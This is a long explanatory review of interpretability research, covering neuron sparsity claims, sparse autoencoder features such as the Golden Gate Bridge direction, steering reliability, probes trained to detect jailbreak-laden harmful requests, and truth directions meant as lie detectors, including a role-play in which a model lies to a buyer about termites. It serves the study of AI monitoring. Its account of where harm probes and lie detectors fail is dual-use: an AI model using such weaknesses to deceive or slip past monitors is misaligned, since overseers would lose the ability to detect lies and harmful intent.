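The boldest claims came from the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that adds *w* in some contexts and −*w* in others has two poles. About 7% more had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and newer models, but calls the essay a working hypothesis and its audits preliminary.

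*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic companion study, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

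They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
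- When the team switched a neuron off and put back activations guessed from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, among strong activations.
- Text written to fit the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Even a vague description such as "something about Colorado" would distinguish the right passages from random ones, so the 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The simulation test is more demanding because a guess has to be correct token by token to restore the model's predictions.

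### The dispute over weak activations

All of these results give most weight to strong activations. Oikarinen and Weng had found, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small part of its causal effect. Weaker activations often came from very different inputs, which nobody could reliably predict from the strongest examples. If that holds generally, a description of a neuron's strongest activations leaves out most of the neuron's effect.

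Tigges and colleagues reply that removing the weak activations does little harm. They report that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top 3% or bottom 3%. The two findings may be compatible, because 6% of all activations is a much larger set than the few strongest examples that older descriptions relied on.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), challenged the size of the effect. Goodfire's 92.2% left out the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token and that Goodfire did not touch. When the shared expert is counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. If the rule ranks all the neurons together, keeping 12% is enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The model is still sparse by these figures, but less so than Goodfire's figure suggested.

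The same group measured 23 open models, all with the same permitted rise in loss. In the four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
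| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. A full account of what the largest Gemma model does on one token would still have to explain over a quarter of a million neurons. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, so these counts do not contradict Arora and colleagues.

Average loss is also a poor guide to rare facts. If a model could no longer recall an obscure chief executive, its average loss on ordinary text would barely change. Someone editing the model who cares about such a fact can't assume that weak activations are unnecessary.

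### What counts as one job

The 90% estimate also depends on how broadly someone defines a job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes several criteria researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: it might fire on a coherent set of inputs, detect one concept reliably, have a short description, play one causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. The John neuron doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it arguably plays one causal role.

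Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on the definition, but thinks it matters little compared with why a neuron groups things together. The superposition hypothesis predicts that neurons combine unrelated things merely because these rarely interfere with each other. Cammarata instead sees "recursive generalisation", in which the range of things a neuron detects expands from a starting point during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to detect unrelated things until it turned out that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

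These explanations are plausible, but a determined interpreter can find a link between almost any two things. Predictions guard against this better, so Goodfire's simulations are stronger evidence than the examples. Even so, Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so the pressure to compress is greater there, and compressing everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be readable while the activations passed between layers remain compressed, and a probe on the stream would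 pick up interference that reading a neuron directly would avoid.

### Unusual text and misleading connections

A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may do something else on text that nobody tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recommends tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers most need an explanation to hold in these situations. The concern is reasonable, because the baseball neuron looked much cleaner on news articles than on Wikipedia.

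Goodfire's synthetic texts partly address this problem by showing that a description can predict strong activations beyond the examples collected. But someone who writes texts to fit a description is unlikely to find a second use of the neuron that the description misses. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

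Even a complete set of accurate labels might not explain how a model behaves. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that components communicate through a residual stream with limited room, so two unrelated components can have a large weight between them even though the model never uses that connection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found many connections between learned features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Anyone who read the weights like a computer program would mistake some of these accidental connections for ones the model uses.

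Tracing a circuit on a particular prompt avoids the unused connections, because only active components count. The resulting explanation covers that prompt, or prompts like it, and may not hold for others. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to a full account of a model's parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the team says it is putting more effort into work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring what models think but do not write down.

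## Features found by sparse autoencoders: the Golden Gate Bridge direction

Sparse autoencoders were the usual way to look for a model's features before some researchers returned to neurons in 2026. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped that this would separate features stored in superposition. In 2024, Anthropic used one to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplified that direction until the model claimed to be the bridge. In later comparisons, simpler methods often did better at both detecting concepts and steering models towards them.

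### How the dictionary is learned

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes how active each feature is:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · *x* + *cᵢ*)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The vectors *dᵢ* form the dictionary. Each feature therefore has one vector for reading, *eᵢ*, and another for writing, *dᵢ*. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimise the average of this loss over activations from many texts:

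|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length |*dᵢ*| because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making *fᵢ* small and *dᵢ* long. Nobody specifies which concepts to look for. After training, people or language models label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

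The penalty can make the autoencoder underestimate strengths, an error called shrinkage, and merge separate concepts into one entry. Suppose the activation (3, 4) represents "bridge" along (1, 0) and "San Francisco" along (0, 1), and λ is 1. With one dictionary entry for each concept, the loss is lowest at strengths of 2.5 and 3.5, not 3 and 4, because slightly underestimating each strength reduces the penalty. A single entry along (0.6, 0.8) for "bridge in San Francisco" needs only one strength, 4.5, and lowers the total loss from 6.5 to 4.75. If the two concepts often occur together, training may therefore favour the combined entry even though the model represents them separately.

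### The bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

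Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal value to test whether it affected the model's output. Claude then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version of the model with the amplified feature online for 24 hours as a research demonstration, according to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*.

Other features had more precise effects. One feature responded to errors in computer code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero. When the researchers amplified it on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on code with an error, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the error. Another feature responded to functions that add numbers. Amplifying it made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

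A feature can also affect the model's output without being amplified. To complete "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the model must infer that John is sad. The two features that most strongly favoured "sad" over "happy" represented sadness and the wish to be alone. The most active features included less useful ones, such as one for "be" in "want to be", so activity is an imperfect guide to which features the model uses.

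### What amplifying a feature changes

Researchers hold a feature at a chosen value α by rewriting one term of the sum. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps: compute the reconstruction, note its error *x* − *x̂*, replace *fᵢ* with α, and add the error back. Everything else cancels, leaving

*x* + (α − *fᵢ*)*dᵢ*

On text unrelated to the bridge, *fᵢ* is zero, so the edit adds a fixed vector. This is ordinary steering with a direction taken from a dictionary, and it causes interference like any other steering.

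Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature tenfold is a poor test of whether it can be edited alone, because strong steering most disturbs the readings of features whose directions overlap with the steered one. Nearby features in the autoencoder's dictionary included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco.

Amplifying the feature also brought the bridge into conversations about other things and changed how the model described itself. This effect was much broader than changing one fact, such as the bridge's location or colour, and leaving the rest alone. The experiment shows that amplifying a direction can reliably introduce a topic, but not that the direction contains a separate, editable record of what the model knows about that topic.

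### A comparison with simpler methods

A few striking examples can't establish how well a method works in general. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary features with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler kinds of direction. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published labels of dictionary features, so the test included only concepts for which a feature supposedly existed.

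For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and the researchers paired these with 72 that did not. The simplest competitor, difference of means, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Wu and colleagues then tested two abilities:

- Detection: they measured how often a method gave a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense.
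- Steering: the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

A model that answers a recipe request by saying it is a bridge would therefore score zero. To avoid favouring methods that happened to start at a good strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, used half of the instructions to choose the best one, and reported results on the other half.

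| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

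Dictionary features did worse than difference of means on both tasks, partly because the feature labels were poor. Choosing the feature that best separated the labelled texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, scoring 0.914.

Selecting features better did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for the linear probe, which had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. Even in theory, detecting a concept and changing it require different vectors, and in these tests the best vectors for detection were often nearly useless for steering. ReFT-r1 did well on both tasks because its training rewarded both.

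Templeton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about difference vectors in a few case studies. They subtracted activations for one or a few examples without a concept from activations for examples with it. Most of the resulting vectors failed to steer Claude, even where features succeeded. The small number of examples may explain the disagreement. The difference between two texts' activations reflects every way the texts differ, including ways unrelated to the concept, and averaging over many pairs removes much of the unrelated part. An existing dictionary of features may still have an advantage when there is very little labelled data.

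### Choosing better features

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimates what dictionary features can do. They labelled features in two layers of Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They then removed rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

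On several forums, these features steered about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in *AxBench*, but less well overall than prompting. Filtering them by their likely effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen mostly by the inputs that activated them often had the expected effect too.

The two results are compatible because the studies chose their features differently. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and had to find a feature for it, however poor the match. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only their best matches and chose a steering strength separately for each one. Their result is good evidence that some dictionary features can be steered well, but it does not help someone whose concept has no good match. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on the original concepts, which suggests the tags were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering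 as "controlled damage" to the model, and consider it more useful for checking a feature's label than for controlling a product.

### Detecting harmful requests

Dictionary features might still make better monitors, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by training probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect requests for help with something harmful.

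The training set had 4,046 requests. Some contained jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and some only looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contains. A separate set of 3,850 requests came from different sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds of request. A probe that used a single dictionary feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

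One possible explanation is that the dictionary missed a feature for harmful intent. Another is that the model has no such feature and the linear probe combines many others. Either would be a problem for someone who wants to find and monitor a single dictionary entry. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar result from a broader comparison, in which dictionary probes did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions.

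The features did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data. Harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned to detect the formatting instead of harmful intent. They fixed the formatting before running the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probes. After these and other negative results, they gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them as a tool for exploring data and unexplained behaviour.

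### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstructions in Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was missing. Researchers test whether the missing part matters by replacing the activation with its reconstruction during a run and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. A common score, described in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), is the resulting rise in loss divided by the rise when zeros replace the activation.

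This score can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when the activations are replaced with zeros, and rises to 2.4 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The reconstruction adds only 5% as much loss as the zeros do, but it still raises the loss by 20%, far more than the 2.9% that Goodfire accepted when it removed weak neuron activations.

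Steering usually adds the reconstruction error back, which restores the information that the sparse autoencoder fails to capture. A monitor that uses only the features can't do this. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes were significantly worse at detecting new kinds of harmful request. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information about harmful intent that a linear probe could have detected in the original activations.

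A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from known features and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The 65% figure for Claude is therefore weak evidence of how many of its features the dictionary found.

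### Dictionaries that change with size

If a dictionary listed the model's own features, a larger one should add missing features and leave the others as they were. Templeton and colleagues did find additions, such as a group of earthquake features that the smallest dictionary lacked. But existing features also split. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. These may all be useful descriptions at different levels of detail, but then the number of "San Francisco" directions depends on the size of the dictionary and not only on the model. (Dictionaries can also split a curved feature, such as the days of the week, into several separate directions.)

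The features also depend on the training run. Jørgensen and Hansen caution that a dictionary may not be exhaustive, citing Paulo and Belrose's 2026 paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If two equally good dictionaries contain different features, a feature's presence in one of them is weak evidence that the model uses it as a unit.

The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. From this pattern, Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. They suspected that finding all the model's features would take more computing power than training the model did.

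A model may still represent something that has no feature of its own in the dictionary, because several broader features can identify it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify. Someone could then identify the city from these two features but could not switch it off alone, because removing "in New York state" would also affect Buffalo, and removing "large non-capital city" would also affect Chicago.

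### Plausible features in random networks

The most common evidence that a feature is real is that its label makes sense. To test how strong this evidence is, Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, which erased everything the models had learned. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and used the description to judge whether highlighted words in a text matched the feature's activity.

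In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to around chance. This suggests that much of the apparent structure comes from the text. Even in a random network, "bridge" has the same input vector each time it appears, so a feature that responds to "bridge" is easy to find and describe.

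However, features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. These results do little to discredit the bridge feature, because it responded to the same landmark in several alphabets and in pictures, which a random network would not have learned to connect. They are a better reason to doubt average interpretability scores, which may be high simply because many features detect single words.

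Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on trained language models, this time making parts of the sparse autoencoder random. They forced either its directions or its patterns of activity to keep random values, and compared the results with those of fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
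| Changing the output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the strongest reason not to treat a successful intervention as proof. If partly random features change the output as effectively as learned ones, then success on that test does not show that training has found the model's own units. Some learned features may still be such units, but these tests can't distinguish them from arbitrary ones.

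### When steering goes the wrong way

Braun also measured how often steering backfires on individual inputs. These experiments used difference-of-means vectors, so the results apply to dictionary features only by analogy. In one of the 36 datasets, each question offers a choice such as $10 now or $100 in a week. Braun recorded the model's activation after each of the two answers and averaged the difference between them over 250 questions to get a steering vector for short-sightedness. Braun then measured, on 500 new questions, whether adding the vector made the short-sighted answer more likely relative to the other.

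Across all the behaviours, steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%, and 50% is no better than chance.

Two measurements predicted which behaviours would steer well. One was how closely the differences for individual questions pointed in the same direction as their average. Suppose three questions give the differences (2, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, 0). Their average is (1, 0), which points 45 degrees away from each of the first two and directly opposite the third. Adding this average to the activation for the third question would move it away from the desired answer. In the least steerable datasets, the individual differences were typically more than four times as long as their average, because they largely cancelled out when averaged. In the most steerable datasets, they were about twice as long.

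The other predictor was how well the activations for the two answers separated along the steering direction. The lengths of the activation differences varied by similar amounts for steerable and unsteerable behaviours, so this variation did not seem to cause the unreliability. Both predictors can help identify behaviours for which a steering vector will be unreliable, but Braun did not use them to predict which individual inputs would go wrong.

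Other directions separated the two answers much better, even for behaviours for which steering worked badly. This doesn't prove that a good direction was available, because Braun fitted these directions to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured separation on the same activations. With so many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of that size.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt styles had cosines as low as 0.07, so some were almost perpendicular. The vectors tended to work on the same behaviours but often on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt styles, one vector tended to work best on the questions where the other worked worst. If each vector matched the single direction in which the model stores short-sightedness, they should have failed on the same questions.

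## A direction for true and false statements

A single direction for truth would be more useful to a safety monitor than a direction for a bridge or a personality trait. The monitor could compare what a model writes with what the model represents as true, to catch lies on any subject. Researchers have found directions that separate simple true statements from simple false ones very accurately. They disagree about whether these directions represent truth or something that usually accompanies it. Later studies found that the directions often fail on other kinds of tasks.

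### A search without labels

A truth probe would be most useful for statements people cannot check, but nobody can label those statements to train it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a direction using only a rule of logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and relies on the rule that exactly one of them is true.

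CCS records the activation at the last token of each statement. It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" statement, and does the same for "no", to remove the effect of the words themselves. Finally, it trains a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities for the two answers to one question, training minimises the average of

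(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is the consistency condition, that the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 0.99 and 0.01 give almost 0.

The loss is the same if the probe swaps the two probabilities, so CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only one of the models built like today's chat models, CCS was right 61.7% of the time.

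Burns and colleagues also tried to separate what a model represents from what it outputs. They put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, which lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers. The experiment did not involve a deceptive model.

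### Probes that fail on "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS on a 33-billion-weight LLaMA model, using statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In the last layer, one probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both of CCS's conditions. This probe was a small non-linear network, which may detect a difference that subtracting averages would hide from a linear probe, but Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results from the other versions they tried.

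They also explain why no rule of this kind can single out truth. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" is therefore as consistent as a probe for "true", and the same holds for any other property of sentences. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out a related problem, which is that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge, when it may not be.

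Training on labelled statements did not solve the problem with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier method in which a small neural network learns from labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The network classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly without having trained on that topic. On negated versions of those facts, it was right 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53% to 60%.

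### The difference between true and false

A score well below 50% means that the probe has found something related to truth, but its predictions are reversed on negated statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated what that something might be in three sizes of Llama 2. They wrote sets of simple statements that the models were very likely to understand. Some said which country a city is in, some translated a Spanish word, and some compared two numbers. Other sets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

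First they looked for the activations that affect the model's verdict. They asked Llama 2 13B whether Chicago is in Canada, then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run about Toronto. The verdict changed most when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement or at the end of the prompt. For their probes, they used activations from the end of the statement, where the model has read the whole statement but not yet given a verdict.

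The direction points from the mean activation for false statements to the mean for true ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations as true or false. The probes can't have relied on topic or wording, because number comparisons and translations have so little in common. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction.

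To test whether the models use the direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false translations and subtracted it from those of true ones. They then measured how much more likely the model was to output "TRUE" than "FALSE". In the table, 0% means no change, and 100% means the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
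|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 85% | 97% | 81% | 95% |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 33% | 52% | 61% | 100% |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 31% | 73% | 55% | 96% |
| Number comparisons | Difference of means | 26% | 53% | 66% | 103% |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 70% | 54% | 68% | 27% |

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, classified the translations about as well as the difference of means, but editing along its direction often changed the model's verdict much less. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to interference. If another feature overlaps with truth and varies in the training data, logistic regression tilts the probe away from that feature. The tilted probe separates true statements from false ones better, but it no longer points along the direction the model uses. Similarly,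 the best vector for reading "France" differed from the best vector for writing it.

### Likely text and accepted opinion

The last row of the table comes from a control for another possible explanation, that the direction measures how likely a text is. True statements are usually more likely than false ones, and for the translations, truth and the model's estimate of likelihood had a correlation of 0.95. Negation reverses this, because the model assigns the highest probability to France as the country after "The city of Paris is not in". For negated translations, the correlation was −0.89.

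Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely, so likelihood can't explain how well the truth probes classified statements. In the intervention experiments, however, the likelihood direction moved false statements 70% of the way to true in the 13B model, which Marks and Tegmark say they can't explain. They tested every direction on the translations, for which truth and likelihood almost coincide, so these experiments don't establish whether the model was using truth or likelihood.

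It is harder to rule out that a probe is tracking common belief. Researchers can confidently label only statements that nobody disputes, and undisputed true statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify and found in textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann list these and several other properties that a probe could track while scoring almost perfectly. Marks and Tegmark accept that their data can't distinguish truth from these properties. This is a serious problem for a monitor meant to detect when a model has learned something people don't know, because the truth then differs from accepted opinion.

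### Truth and its interaction with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements by proposing two directions in place of one. They approximate the activation of a statement as

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P

where *μ* is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t*_G points from false to true in both cases. The other direction, *t*_P, does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way.

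A made-up example shows how a probe can score below chance. Let *μ* be zero, *t*_G = (1, 0) and *t*_P = (0, 1.5). A difference-of-means probe trained only on the two affirmative statements is (1, 1.5) − (−1, −1.5) = (2, 3). One trained on all four statements is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
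| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

The first probe mixes the two directions and gets both negated statements wrong. With mixed training, the contributions of *t*_P cancel out, leaving a probe along *t*_G. The second number in each activation is positive whenever the sentence mentions Paris together with France, whether or not it contains "not". So *t*_P may represent how closely the two places are associated, an explanation Marks and Tegmark had suggested for their own results.

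Bürger and colleagues found this pattern in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and in three other models. Two directions were still enough when they added statements with "and" and "or". They built a lie detector from *t*_G and a separate direction that distinguishes negated from affirmative statements. The detector was right about 94% of the time on new topics, no better than logistic regression trained on the same mixture. On statements with "and" or "or", it was right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for logistic regression.

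The detector's advantage was clearest on role-playing scenarios. In one, the model plays an estate agent who must sell a house with hidden termites and tells the buyer that there are no pests. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the detector was correct 95% of the time and logistic regression 79%. This is the best evidence here for lie detection, but the test was small, one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, and the prompt contained the fact that the model lied about.

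Two directions may also describe only one stage of the computation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t*_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, *t*_G became dominant and *t*_P's share shrank. A probe trained on affirmative city statements in layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every negated statement the wrong way round, but the same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. The early probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

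### From one task to another

All of these statements are short, and most require the model to recall only a fact or two. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested more varied material. They had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Most probes worked poorly on the other datasets. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between those sets.

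*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found even lower cosines. It compared directions for correct answers to science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions, in five models with up to 8 billion weights. No cosine was above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. The highest was between the science and biology directions in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, where the two had partly converged.

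Such figures can exaggerate how differently a model represents truth in two tasks. Logistic regression tilts each probe away from other features that vary in its dataset, so two probes could detect the same feature and still point in different directions. A cosine of 0.31 is also well above the 0.02 or so that is typical of unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

Azizian and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training a probe on six datasets at once and testing it on a seventh. Training on a mixture should reduce the effect of each dataset's peculiarities, but accuracy on the seventh still fell substantially. No weighted sum of six separate probes, one per dataset, matched a probe trained on the seventh. Six datasets may be too few, since Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes transferred better after training on more than 40.

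The probes also predict different things. Azizian and colleagues label the model's own answers as correct or incorrect, so a confident mistake counts as incorrect. A direction for what the model takes to be true should classify that mistake as true. Their probes may therefore measure something closer to uncertainty, which could well take different forms in arithmetic and in biology.

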